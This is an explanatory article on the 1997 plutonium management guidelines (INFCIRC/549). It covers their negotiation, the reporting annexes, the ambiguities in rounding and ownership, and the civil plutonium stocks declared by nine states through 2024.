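# Voluntary declarations of civil plutonium under the 1997 Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium

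## Why nine states agreed to publish their civil plutonium

The Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium commit nine states to common policies for managing the plutonium in their civil nuclear programmes and to publishing their holdings each year. Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the guidelines at the end of 1997 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Each government adopted the policies by its own decision rather than by treaty, described them in a diplomatic note to the IAEA, and asked the agency to circulate the text to its other members. The agency did so on 16 March 1998 in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), whose document number, INFCIRC/549, is now a short name for the whole arrangement. The IAEA circulates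 the yearly figures in the same way but does not verify them.

China has published no figures for any year after 2016. The arrangement could still be a model if states want to tell each other how much AI compute they have, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems.

### Plutonium and reprocessing

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside nuclear reactors when atoms of uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorb neutrons. By the time operators discharge the fuel, about 1 percent of it has become plutonium. Nobody can make a weapon from this plutonium while it is still mixed with leftover uranium and with waste products, which are so radioactive that people need heavy shielding to handle the fuel.

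After spent fuel has cooled for some years, a reprocessing plant cuts it up, dissolves it in acid and chemically extracts the plutonium, which is usually converted to an oxide powder. Fuel makers can blend this powder with uranium oxide to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which ordinary power reactors can burn in place of some of their uranium fuel. Blending gives little protection until the fuel has been in a reactor. Carlson, Spector and Pomper note in *The Other Fissile Material* (2018) that a chemist can separate the two oxides again without much difficulty, and that the IAEA therefore classes fresh MOX with pure plutonium for security purposes. The guidelines likewise group separated plutonium and the plutonium in fresh fuel as "unirradiated plutonium".

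Civil plutonium differs from the plutonium in warheads in its mix of isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different atomic weights. Weapon designers prefer material that is almost entirely plutonium-239, which they get by taking fuel out of the reactor early. Power station fuel stays in the reactor for years, so some of the plutonium-239 absorbs more neutrons and becomes plutonium-240 and heavier isotopes. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. In a bomb, these can start the chain reaction before the explosive charges have finished compressing the core, which lowers the yield. The mixture also gives off more heat and radiation, which makes the device harder to build and store. But a chain reaction that starts early can still produce a nuclear explosion, and a skilled designer can allow for the heat. Carlson and colleagues say without qualification that a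 state could make military weapons from civil plutonium and that a terrorist group could make a cruder device.

The usual unit for such risks is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the amount of material with which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. This threshold is used for material accounting and inspections and does not describe any particular weapon design. Schaper (1998), in *The Case for Universal Full-Scope Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, says a single warhead needs "just a few kilograms". At 8 kg each, a tonne of separated plutonium would be enough for about 120 weapons.

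### Whom safeguards bind

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which the IAEA tries to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. How far a state must accept them depends on its status under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons, including Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty also recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not require safeguards of them because the inspections are meant to show that a state which has renounced nuclear weapons is not secretly making them from civil material, and these five have not renounced them.

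All five nuclear-weapon states have signed voluntary-offer agreements, in which a government lists facilities and the IAEA may choose some of them to inspect. Only the listed facilities need to keep their accounts to the IAEA's standard. Safeguards in France and the United Kingdom went further in practice, because Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, applied its own to all civil material in both countries. Schaper points out that the two governments could still withdraw material for defence purposes, and Euratom's controls on it then ended. The United States, Russia and China could move plutonium freely between civil and military uses.

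Before 1997, no common rule required the five nuclear-weapon states to tell anyone how much civil plutonium they had. The other four states reported their stocks to the IAEA, but the IAEA keeps those accounts confidential. Safeguards are meant to warn other governments of misuse in time for them to react, and cannot prevent it by themselves. Carlson and colleagues doubt that the warning would come early enough for separated plutonium, because a state that had made its preparations could turn a civil stock into weapons within months, or on some estimates weeks. That worry is much older than the guidelines, and the first responses to it were much more ambitious than publishing figures.

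### The failed plan for international storage

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their own bombs until the controls were in place. Part of the idea survived in the IAEA's Statute of 1956, which lets the agency require states to deposit with it any plutonium beyond their current needs. The agency would return the plutonium when they had a use for it. No member has tried to put the provision into effect.

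Interest in international plutonium storage revived after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research programme that it had called peaceful. The United States pressed other countries to give up reprocessing, but they refused. A large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle from 1977 to 1980 resolved few of their differences, though it supported international storage. Kupp (1983) makes the case for storage in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, describing separated plutonium "in a bottle, tank or canister" as an easy target for diversion. An early IAEA paper on the subject proposed a system, uniform across countries, to regulate the release of plutonium for export and domestic use.

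In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General convened an expert group to work out a scheme for storing plutonium under international control. The group started from the idea that states would hand over any separated plutonium they did not currently need for reactors, fuel manufacture or research. Berkhout (1997), in *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, identifies three points that stalled the work: what counted as "excess", on what conditions the agency would release the material, and where the stores would be. The release conditions were the hardest to settle, because the experts disagreed about whether an international agency should be able to refuse to return a government's own plutonium. In the strict version, a state that wanted its plutonium back would submit a statement of use, and the IAEA would release the material only if it judged the purpose peaceful. In the loose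 version, states would register surplus stocks if they wished and get them back on request.

For three years the expert group developed a single concept. Then, in early 1982, a number of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original (de Montmollin, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*, 1983). Turrentine, of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained in *International Plutonium Storage* (1983) that some participants had "broke[n] ranks". The holders of plutonium also had reservations. A British minister told MPs in March 1982 that Britain was taking a full part but expected to store only plutonium from its own reprocessing plants (UK Parliament, *Plutonium Storage*). The group sent all three versions to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any. The Director General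 asked the Board to let the study continue, but it did not agree; according to Carlson and colleagues, the states with civil plutonium programmes saw no need at that time for multilateral involvement.

Berkhout concludes from this and the other failed schemes that governments thought the loss of sovereignty over their fuel policy would outweigh any gain in security, and that those with reprocessing programmes maintained that ordinary safeguards were enough.

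### Stocks that had lost their purpose

By the early 1990s, the amount of civil plutonium had grown. The countries that built reprocessing plants had done so largely to supply fast breeder reactors, which run on plutonium and can produce more of it than they consume. Planners in the 1970s expected nuclear power to grow quickly and uranium to run short. Berkhout cites a 1977 forecast that forty-six countries outside the communist bloc would have commercial reprocessing plants by 1990. Nuclear power grew much more slowly than expected, prospectors found more uranium, and breeders proved expensive and in some cases unsafe. But electricity companies in several countries had signed large contracts with the British and French plants in 1978 and 1979, and the plants kept separating plutonium even though the reactors meant to use it did not exist.

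The IAEA Bulletin (1993) put the world's separated civil plutonium at 86 tonnes at the end of 1992. Five years later, the estimate in the IAEA Bulletin (1998) was about 170 tonnes, or more than 21,000 significant quantities. Better reporting may account for some of the increase, but stocks were also growing. In 1997, reprocessing plants separated about 24 tonnes while reactors used only nine, adding 15 tonnes to the stores. At that rate, the stock would grow by 75 tonnes in five years, close to the difference between the two estimates.

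Observers disagreed about whether the surplus was temporary. The IAEA expected new MOX factories to bring supply and use into balance within a few years, after which the stock would level off at around 130 tonnes. Berkhout reproduced a projection in which it reached about 250 tonnes by 2010. That projection was more accurate, at least about the direction, because stocks have kept growing.

Disarmament was about to create a second supply of plutonium. The United States and Russia were due to retire thousands of warheads under their arms-reduction treaties, releasing at least 50 tonnes of plutonium in each country. On 27 September 1993 the United States announced that it would voluntarily place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The National Academies called the offer important because neither country had any monitoring of its dismantled weapons in place. Other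 governments had an obvious interest in ensuring that the surplus plutonium was not secretly returned to weapons.

Japan had sent much of its spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing and was bringing the plutonium home by sea, which drew protests abroad. It was the only country in East Asia without nuclear weapons that had a large reprocessing programme. South Korea and Taiwan had wanted the same technology but had given it up under American pressure, which inclined them to disapprove of Japan's stocks. Berkhout and Schaper agree that Japan's government wanted to convince others that its intentions were not military, and hoped that openness would make them more tolerant of its plutonium industry. By 1995 Japan was publishing its own figures every year, well before any common guidelines required it to.

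### The talks of 1992 to 1997

At the end of 1992 Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, invited the countries with the largest civil plutonium stocks to discuss whether the material needed some form of international management. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, dates the first of these meetings to December. The meetings briefly discussed the old storage plan, which had been inactive for years. In November 1993 the IAEA issued a "non-paper", a discussion document without official standing, on further confidence-building measures for plutonium and for highly enriched uranium (HEU), the other main material for nuclear weapons.

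The states with plutonium decided to settle the terms among themselves instead of having the IAEA mediate, and formed an independent working group. The IAEA provided a meeting place and, like Euratom, attended as an observer. The group admitted only countries with a substantial civil nuclear industry, on the understanding that others might adopt the resulting guidelines later. India, which reprocessed fuel but was not a party to the NPT, was not a member. Berkhout calls Japan the chief sponsor of the talks.

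The nine states took about five years to agree, partly because their interests differed. Germany, Japan, Belgium and Switzerland, the four without nuclear weapons, were already under full safeguards and resented being the only ones. In a separate negotiation over stronger IAEA inspections, which ended in May 1997, they had all complained that rules binding only states like them would put their industries at a disadvantage. Plutonium guidelines that applied equally to the five nuclear-weapon states appealed to them for the same reason. The United States, which had given up civil reprocessing, wanted the group to do more than publish figures. Russia and China had little habit of disclosing information. Schaper explains that Soviet officials had watched the people who worked with nuclear material more than the material itself, and that plants reported from their ledgers without measuring what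 they held. Russia did not adopt measured balances as the basis of its national accounts until a new law in November 1995.

Outside pressure also helped. The 1995 NPT conference asked for more openness about civil plutonium, including the size of stocks. In 1996, the leaders of the Group of Seven and Russia met in Moscow and endorsed safeguards on surplus weapons material "as soon as practicable". The nine states reached agreement in autumn 1997.

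### What they left out

International custody was the first of the stronger ideas to be dropped, apparently without anyone defending it. The IAEA's meetings had only touched on it. When the German foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, called for an "international plutonium regime" in December 1993, he was thinking more of managing plutonium in civil use safely than of a common store. Berkhout's account of the United States' requests does not include custody. The governments that would have had to hand over their plutonium were now writing the rules, so it is hard to see who would have pushed for it.

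The United States proposed a specific timetable for reducing civil plutonium, but the other participants rejected it because they expected to have large and growing stocks for years to come. The guidelines instead set a general aim of balancing supply and demand, and allow for "reasonable working stocks", which they do not define.

The record is less clear on why HEU was left out. Berkhout reports that the United States wanted states to declare their HEU along with their plutonium, but European and Russian opposition kept it out. The objection was commercial, because companies traded HEU internationally, unlike plutonium, and regarded their inventories as confidential. Yet in notes sent to the IAEA on 1 December 1997, only days after Berkhout's paper appeared, Belgium, Germany, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom all wrote that HEU should come under similar guidelines and that they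 meant to consult like-minded governments about it. Russia and China did not. Berkhout does not name the Europeans who objected, so they may not have been the four European states that wrote this. Those four may also have objected only to dealing with HEU in the same document, and been happy to promise talks on it later. Schaper, who had spoken with officials in the German foreign ministry, thought that HEU guidelines would be harder to negotiate than the plutonium ones, because the nuclear-weapon states fuelled submarines with HEU and did not want to discuss it.

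By her account, most of the argument was about surplus military plutonium. The group struggled to agree on when this material should fall under the guidelines, and debated at length whether a government had to have "designated" or "declared" it as no longer needed for defence. Germany wanted the nuclear-weapon states to commit firmly to placing it under international safeguards and objected to the words "as soon as practicable", which could allow indefinite delay. Germany did not prevail, and the phrase appears in the notes of China, Russia and the United Kingdom. China and Russia added that they would report surplus military plutonium only after they had transferred it to peaceful uses, which leaves the timing to them.

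China was the most reluctant of the nine; Schaper writes that it found any obligation concerning its fuel cycle too intrusive. Its reluctance shows in the wording of its commitment, which was to publish only what two sub-paragraphs of the guidelines specified, whereas Russia, Japan and the United States undertook to publish regular information on how they met their responsibilities for plutonium.

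In its note to the IAEA, each government states its own "continuing intention" and hopes that other states will adopt similar policies, but it promises nothing to the other eight. This commitment is weaker than Schaper expected. Schaper thought the guidelines would become the first international agreement to place control obligations on all the nuclear-weapon states.

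## What the guidelines ask each state to report

The guidelines consist of fifteen short paragraphs and three annexes. One paragraph commits a government to publishing figures, and most of the others set out how it should account for its civil plutonium, guard it, ship it and plan its use. The negotiators wrote the text as a template with blanks for the government's name, and each of the nine governments sent the IAEA its own copy under a covering note. The copies are almost identical, but the covering notes differ in ways that affect what some of the states report.

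### Which plutonium counts

Paragraph 2 covers separated plutonium, plutonium in fresh mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, plutonium in other unirradiated products, and plutonium still being made into any of these. All of it meets the test in paragraph 1 for material that needs special precautions, because a weapon maker could use it without first irradiating or enriching it. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) also meets this test. The governments also acknowledge in paragraph 1 that HEU and spent fuel are sensitive, but the handling rules apply to neither.

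Under paragraph 3, the guidelines apply to all plutonium in peaceful nuclear activities, and to other plutonium once the government concerned has designated it as no longer required for defence. They do not cover plutonium in warheads and military reserves, and each nuclear-weapon state decides whether and when to bring part of its military stock under them.

Paragraph 4 of the guidelines excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, which is unsuitable for weapons and gives off so much heat that engineers use it to power spacecraft. It also excludes gram quantities and the plutonium in instrument sensors. The last exceptions are plutonium that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards and plutonium on which it has ended safeguards, usually because the material is too dilute to recover in practice.

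### Accounting, guarding and shipping

Paragraph 9 requires each state to keep a measured account of its plutonium. The state divides its plants into "material balance areas", and for each area the operator records everything that enters and leaves. These records give the book inventory, the amount that should be there. The operator also measures the physical inventory, the amount that is actually there, and must account for any difference. The guidelines take these terms from the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, so the requirement added little for the four states without nuclear weapons. It added more for Russia, which had inherited the Soviet practice of reporting from ledgers without measuring the stock.

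Japan's Cabinet Office publishes these calculations in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), though the guidelines do not require it. Japan's reprocessing plants began 2025 with 3,784 kg. During the year the operators moved 1.0 kg into waste from which they could not yet recover it, moved 0.9 kg back into the stock, and wrote off 0.5 kg for radioactive decay. When they measured the stock, they found 3.2 kg less than their records showed. Accountants call this difference "material unaccounted for", and it can come from measurement errors or from powder sticking to the equipment. With rounding, the year ended at 3,781 kg. Paragraph 9 also calls for regular verification of the accounts, but lets each state decide who does it.

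The rules on guarding plutonium become stricter as the quantity rises. From 15 grams, a state must control access to the area. From 500 grams, it must add a physical barrier and constant surveillance. From 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity, it must admit only people it has checked for trustworthiness, and the guards must be in close contact with response forces. A state may store more than 15 grams of separated plutonium only at reprocessing plants, fuel factories and sites it has authorised for storage, and it should bear in mind that fewer sites are safer.

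Paragraphs 10 to 12 deal with exports. Before a government allows more than 50 grams of plutonium a year to go to a country without nuclear weapons, it must obtain formal assurances that the recipient government will use the plutonium only for peaceful purposes, keep it under IAEA safeguards, protect it physically, and not pass it to a third country without the supplier's consent. For separated plutonium, the supplier also requires a certificate giving the quantity, approximate delivery date, destination, intended use and expected timetable for using it.

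The two governments then discuss the proposed shipment, considering, among other things, what the recipient has published about its holdings of separated plutonium and its strategy for using them. The guidelines give the published figures no other practical use. If a country already has large stocks and few reactors able to burn them, the supplier can ask why it wants more. But paragraph 12 only obliges the governments to talk, and does not specify a stock above which the supplier should refuse.

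On a literal reading, the certificate and discussion required by paragraphs 11 and 12 do not apply to finished MOX fuel, because paragraph 2 lists MOX fuel and separated plutonium as different things. The 1.3 tonnes of plutonium that Japan brought back from France in 2025 travelled as MOX fuel. Such a shipment needs the formal assurances in paragraph 10, but arguably nothing more. This gap is odd because plutonium is easy to separate chemically from fresh MOX.

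### The aim of balance

Under paragraph 13, each government commits to managing plutonium in ways that are consistent with its own fuel-cycle decisions and that lead to either peaceful use or safe, permanent disposal. Its strategy must take into account the risk of proliferation, particularly while plutonium is in storage; the protection of workers, the public and the environment; the value of the material and the cost of managing it; and "the importance of balancing supply and demand". A government can therefore weigh the need to balance supply and demand against the plutonium's value as fuel.

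The wording makes it difficult to prove that a state has broken the commitment. Demand includes "reasonable working stocks", and the state should achieve balance "as soon as practical". A government whose stock has risen every year can reply that it is building up working stocks for reactors that will open later, because the text sets no limit on those stocks and no deadline for achieving balance.

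### What states promise to publish

In paragraph 14, each government promises to publish occasional brief statements of its strategy for nuclear power and its plans for plutonium. The guidelines leave the timing of these statements open. Switzerland, for example, sent the IAEA a document on its nuclear energy policy and its recycling of plutonium in September 2007. Each government also promises to publish two annual figures, a statement of its unirradiated plutonium, using the form in Annex B, and an estimate of the plutonium in its spent civil reactor fuel, using the form in Annex C.

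The figures describe stocks on 31 December, but the guidelines set no date by which a state must send them. The IAEA's list of declarations shows that submission times vary widely. Switzerland sent its figures for the end of 2023 on 19 January 2024, while the United States sent its figures for the end of 2017 in August 2019. Belgium sent its figures for 2005 and 2006 together in February 2008. The list has no American declaration for the end of 2019. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts, notes in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* that the United States also failed to submit one for 2023.

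Each form has a column in brackets for the previous year's figures. These can partly fill a gap in a state's record, but only if the state resumes reporting. The American declaration for 2024 gave some of the missing data for 2023, including a total of 49 tonnes.

The guidelines have no penalty for a late, incomplete or missing declaration. They do not provide for anyone outside the state to verify the figures, and they have no withdrawal procedure. A government can stop sending declarations without giving notice or reasons. China has sent none since its figures for 2016.

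Official descriptions of how binding the commitment to report is vary slightly. The secretariat's cover page to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning Its Policies* (2011), which is typical, says the American government reports "in keeping with its commitment under the Guidelines". A French note in the IAEA's *Communication Received from France Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium*, with figures for the end of 2019, says France is sending both its plutonium and HEU figures "on a voluntary basis". By the 2024 communication of the same title, with figures for the end of 2023, the French mission was applying those words only to HEU. The difference has no legal effect, because in either case the commitment is a government's statement of its own policy.

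### Review and the change of 2009

In paragraph 15 the governments say they are willing to exchange experience, help each other with practical problems, and review the guidelines together at an agreed time at least five years after notifying the IAEA. They therefore could not hold the review before December 2002, and they set no deadline for it.

The IAEA's list contains one modification, which does not affect reporting. In the IAEA's *Communications received from certain Member States concerning their Policies* (2009), the nine governments announced a new version of paragraph 7, on physical protection. The original paragraph referred to the third revision of the IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material, which by then was out of date. The new version refers to the recommendations "as revised", so later editions apply without another amendment. The notes in the French edition,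 the IAEA's *Communications reçues de certains États Membres concernant les dispositions* (2009), are worded almost identically, except that Russia names the fourth revision and any that follow it.

Even this small change took more than two and a half years. Germany sent its note in January 2007, seven other states followed in early February, and Belgium sent the last in October 2008. The IAEA circulated the notes in August 2009. Because each state has its own copy of the guidelines, all nine governments must separately make the same change to alter the common text. They would also have to adopt a tighter reporting rule separately, and any state that disliked it could keep the old one.

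### Annex B, the form for unirradiated plutonium

The four lines of Annex B together cover all the unirradiated plutonium in a country. Its three notes show who owns the plutonium and whether any is in transit. The table gives the French figures for the end of 2023 and the Japanese figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Tonnes of plutonium | France, end of 2023 | Japan, end of 2024 | Japan, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
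| Line 1: separated, in product stores at reprocessing plants | 63.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Line 2: in the course of manufacture, or in unfinished products | 7.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Line 3: in fresh MOX fuel or other finished products | 39.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Line 4: separated, held elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of the four lines | 110.7 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| Note (i): part of the sum that belongs to foreign bodies | 14.45 | 0 | 0 |
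| Note (ii): the country's own plutonium abroad, not in the sum | under 0.05 | 35.8 | 34.5 |
| Note (iii): in international shipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Japanese columns show how the form records a shipment. When the MOX fuel arrived from France, the figure on line 3 rose by about 1.3 tonnes and the figure in note (ii) fell by the same amount. The plutonium in Japan increased, but the amount Japan owned remained 44.4 tonnes.

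The form does not require states to give the isotopic composition of their plutonium. They report a tonne from a dismantled warhead the same way as a tonne from power station fuel, although the isotopes differ. Japan voluntarily reports how much of its plutonium is fissile (plutonium-239 and plutonium-241). At the end of 2025, this was 6,637 kg of the 9,911 kg in the country, or about two thirds.

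States also sort their plutonium into the four lines differently. Japan includes plutonium still passing through its reprocessing plants in line 1. France puts such plutonium in line 4 ("held elsewhere"), together with material at research centres. Line 4 is a small part of France's stock. In the United States, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, it contains 44.8 of the country's 49.4 tonnes, most of it probably in weapon components. The totals are therefore easier to compare between countries than the individual lines.

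States do not always use the form's exact wording. In 2002 a correction to the IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning Its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2002) replaced the wording of lines 2 and 3 in three sets of Chinese figures with that of Annex B. Japan's current wording of line 3 explicitly includes MOX fuel loaded into a reactor but not yet used. Note (iii) in the 1997 form covers plutonium in shipment that is included in the four lines, but Japan's version covers plutonium in shipment that is not included in them. To avoid omitting or double-counting plutonium at sea on 31 December, a reader would need to know which version each government had used. Japan reported nothing in shipment at the end of 2024 or 2025, so the difference did not affect the figures for those years.

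Some governments have left parts of the form empty. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004), tabulated the declarations for 1996 to 2003 and found that Germany never reported how much of the plutonium on its territory belonged to others, or how much German plutonium was abroad. Belgium never reported foreign-owned plutonium. Russia at first included line 2 in line 1 and afterwards left line 2 blank. Switzerland left lines 1 and 2 blank every year, which probably meant zero, since it has no reprocessing plant. The form does not distinguish a blank that means zero from one that means the government preferred not to give the figure.

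### What rounding can hide

States round each figure in Annex B to the nearest 100 kg, so a figure can differ from the true amount by up to 50 kg, or about six significant quantities. For amounts under 50 kg, a state may report "less than 50 kg".

Rounding errors in each line can also add up. Japan's four lines for the end of 2025 sum to 10.0 tonnes, although the correct total is 9.9. Before rounding, the lines are about 3,781, 3,267, 2,751 and 113 kg. Rounding raises the first three by a total of 101 kg and lowers the last by 13 kg, so the sum is about 88 kg too high. If all four lines were off by the maximum of 50 kg in the same direction, the total would be wrong by 200 kg, or 25 significant quantities.

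The form allows a state to report a small amount on any line as "less than 50 kg", which can leave its total uncertain. For the end of 2024, Belgium declared no plutonium in line 1 and an amount above zero but below 50 kg in each of the other three lines. Its total could be anywhere from a few grams to almost 150 kg, which is about eighteen significant quantities. Switzerland voluntarily reports a narrower figure of "less than 2 kg", and China's last declaration gave 40.9 kg instead of "less than 50 kg".

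States' accounts are precise enough to allow finer rounding. The Institute for Science and International Security considered that states should know their holdings, especially of recently separated plutonium, to well within 100 kg, and Japan publishes its own to the kilogram. The rounded figures are adequate for following a stock of 100 tonnes over the years, but they are too coarse to reveal the loss or diversion of enough plutonium for several weapons.

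Radioactive decay adds further uncertainty. Plutonium-241 makes up roughly a tenth of civil plutonium and decays fairly quickly into americium, so a stock shrinks over time even if none is removed. The guidelines give no rule for subtracting this loss. Japan does subtract it, and its plutonium in Britain fell from 21,713 to 21,693 kg during 2025, although the only shipment home that year came from France. The institute warned that if Britain, Russia and the United States did not make this correction, their declarations would overstate their older stocks.

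### Counting the same plutonium twice

A country can hold much more or less plutonium than it owns, so adding one country's holdings to another's ownership figure can count the same material twice. At the end of 2024, France held 113.7 tonnes, the United Kingdom 140.9 and Japan 8.6, for a total of 263.2 tonnes. Japan owned 44.4 tonnes, but 35.8 tonnes of that were abroad, about 21.7 in Britain and 14.1 in France. The British and French holdings already include this material. Adding Japan's 44.4 tonnes to them would give 299.0 tonnes and count the 35.8 tonnes, almost 4,500 significant quantities, twice.

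The total can also be calculated by counting only the plutonium each country owns. France owned 99.25 tonnes of the plutonium in its custody, and the United Kingdom 116.8 tonnes. Adding Japan's 44.4 tonnes gives about 260.5 tonnes. This is less than 263.2 tonnes because it excludes plutonium that belongs to other countries, including 1.58 tonnes that Italy has in Britain.

Only the count by location is complete for all nine states, because it does not depend on the notes to Annex B. Germany still does not report its plutonium abroad, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks amounts to less than a tonne. The panel's own total of about 379 tonnes for the end of 2024 counts plutonium by location.

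Counting plutonium by location shows which government could physically seize it and which inspectors can reach it, while counting by ownership shows who has to find a use for it. Japan's neighbours can see from the location figure that 8.6 tonnes were on Japanese territory at the end of 2024, but the 44.4 tonnes Japan owned are a better guide to how much MOX fuel its reactors will have to burn.

### Annex C, the form for spent fuel

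Annex C has three lines, for plutonium in spent fuel at reactor sites, at reprocessing plants, and elsewhere. The figures are estimates because operators cannot weigh plutonium that is still inside the fuel and must calculate the amount. States round to the nearest tonne and may report amounts below 500 kg simply as less than 500 kg. For the end of 2025, Japan reported 175 tonnes at reactor sites, 27 tonnes at reprocessing plants, and less than 500 kg elsewhere.

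A tonne of plutonium reported in Annex C is far less dangerous than a tonne reported in Annex B. Annex C is useful mainly for showing how much plutonium a country could separate in the future if it had the plants. It has no note on ownership, so France's figure for its reprocessing plants does not show how much of the fuel came from abroad. A note defers the question of how to treat spent fuel that a state buries without reprocessing, because in 1997 no plan for such burial was definite enough for the negotiators to settle it.

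### Nine covering notes

The four governments without nuclear weapons made nearly the same commitments in their covering notes. The nuclear-weapon states differed on what they would report, when former military plutonium would count, and what they would open to safeguards.

| Government | Reports promised | Former military plutonium | Additional safeguards offered | HEU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
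| Belgium, Germany, Japan, Switzerland | All three | Not applicable | None; already under full safeguards | In favour |
| France, United Kingdom | All three | No reservation | All plutonium in peaceful activities, under the IAEA or Euratom | In favour |
| United States | All three | No reservation | All plutonium in peaceful activities, under the IAEA | In favour |
| Russia | All three | Reports only after transfer to peaceful use | Plutonium transferred from military to peaceful use | Silent |
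| China | Strategy statements and Annex B only | Reports only after transfer to peaceful use | Plutonium transferred from military to peaceful use | Silent |

China's narrower promise covers only paragraphs 14(i) and 14(ii), not the annual estimate of plutonium in spent fuel under 14(iii). The IAEA's list is consistent with this, since the notes that China sent with its annual figures mention only unirradiated plutonium. Even when China reported regularly, other governments could not tell from its declarations how much plutonium it had available to separate from spent fuel.

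The reservation about former military plutonium makes the American and Russian totals hard to compare. A government first designates surplus weapons plutonium as no longer needed for defence, and may later transfer it to peaceful use. Under paragraph 3, the guidelines apply from designation. The United States made no reservation, and its 49.4 tonnes appear to include material still in the shape of weapon parts. Russia and China start reporting such plutonium only at the transfer, which may come many years later or never. Russia's 66.1 tonnes for the end of 2024 therefore need not include surplus weapons plutonium that it has designated but not transferred.

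The offers of safeguards differ in a similar way. France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they intended to submit all their plutonium in peaceful activities to safeguards. Russia and China mentioned only plutonium they had moved out of military programmes, and so offered nothing new for plutonium from their own power reactors. All five stated intentions without setting a date. Russia and the United States added that they would work with each other and the IAEA to verify plutonium they no longer needed for defence.

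France, Germany and the United Kingdom, three of the seven governments that favoured similar guidelines for highly enriched uranium (HEU), now add figures for their civil HEU to their plutonium declarations. They have no common form for reporting these figures. France rounds its HEU figures to the nearest kilogram, making them much more precise than its plutonium figures.

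## What the declarations have shown

The nine governments declared about 206 tonnes of unirradiated plutonium for the end of 1996, the first date the declarations covered. By the end of 2024 the total was about 379 tonnes, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). That was about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier. Only eight governments were still reporting by then.

The table gives the amount of plutonium in each country, regardless of who owns it, at four dates. The figures for 1996 and 2007 are sums of the entries that the Institute for Science and International Security copied from the declarations. The 2017 figures come from IPFM's *2017 civilian plutonium declarations submitted to IAEA*.

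| Tonnes of unirradiated plutonium, end of year | 1996 | 2007 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 54.8 | 108.0 | 136.1 | 140.9 |
| of which foreign-owned | 3.8 | 26.8 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| France | 65.4 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 113.7 |
| of which foreign-owned | 30.0 | 27.3 | 15.5 | 14.45 |
| Russia | 28.1 | 44.9 | 59.0 | 66.1 |
| United States | 45.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 5.0 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
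| Germany | 4.9 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Belgium | 2.7 | 1.4 | under 0.15 | under 0.15 |
| Switzerland | 0.1 | under 0.05 | under 0.002 | under 0.002 |
| China | 0 | 0 | no declaration | no declaration |
| Total in the reporting countries | 206 | 305 | 336 | 379 |
| Japanese plutonium abroad (not in the total) | 15.1 | about 38 | 36.7 | 35.8 |

The 2007 figure for Japanese plutonium abroad is the institute's estimate, because Japan had begun to declare only the fissile isotopes in that plutonium.

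Between 1996 and 2024, the combined stocks in Britain, France and Russia grew by about 172 tonnes, nearly all of the overall increase. Rises and falls in the other countries cancelled out.

### Britain, France and Russia

Britain's stock grew fastest in the early years, by almost 5 tonnes a year from 1996 to 2007. Nearly half of the added plutonium belonged to foreign customers, whose spent fuel British plants were reprocessing under contract. Japan now owns 21.7 of the 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium in Britain.

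Britain has since stopped reprocessing, and its stock has stopped growing. Its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, publishes the figures domestically in the same format as the declarations. The *2023 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* put the stock in the product stores at 137.4 tonnes at the end of 2022 and 137.5 tonnes a year later. It was still 137.5 tonnes in the *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. Over the same two years, the plutonium in spent fuel at the reprocessing plants rose from 19 to 21 tonnes, as one would expect if fuel keeps arriving and is not reprocessed.

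Britain owned 116.8 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2024. In February 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2025) told Parliament that it had agreed to let a public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, take ownership of about 1.58 tonnes already in the country from an Italian owner. The Italian owner would pay enough to cover the cost of managing it. On the 2024 figures, the transfer would raise British-owned plutonium to about 118.4 tonnes and leave the total held in Britain at 140.9 tonnes.

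France has become the main source of growth, accounting for 33 tonnes of the 43-tonne rise in the total between 2017 and 2024. In the decade before that, the quantity in France hardly changed because a fall of almost 12 tonnes in foreign-owned plutonium there offset a rise in French-owned plutonium from about 55 to 65 tonnes. French-owned plutonium then reached 91.87 tonnes at the end of 2022, 96.25 a year later and 99.25 at the end of 2024. It has grown by an average of nearly 5 tonnes a year since 2017, more than three times as fast as between 1996 and 2017.

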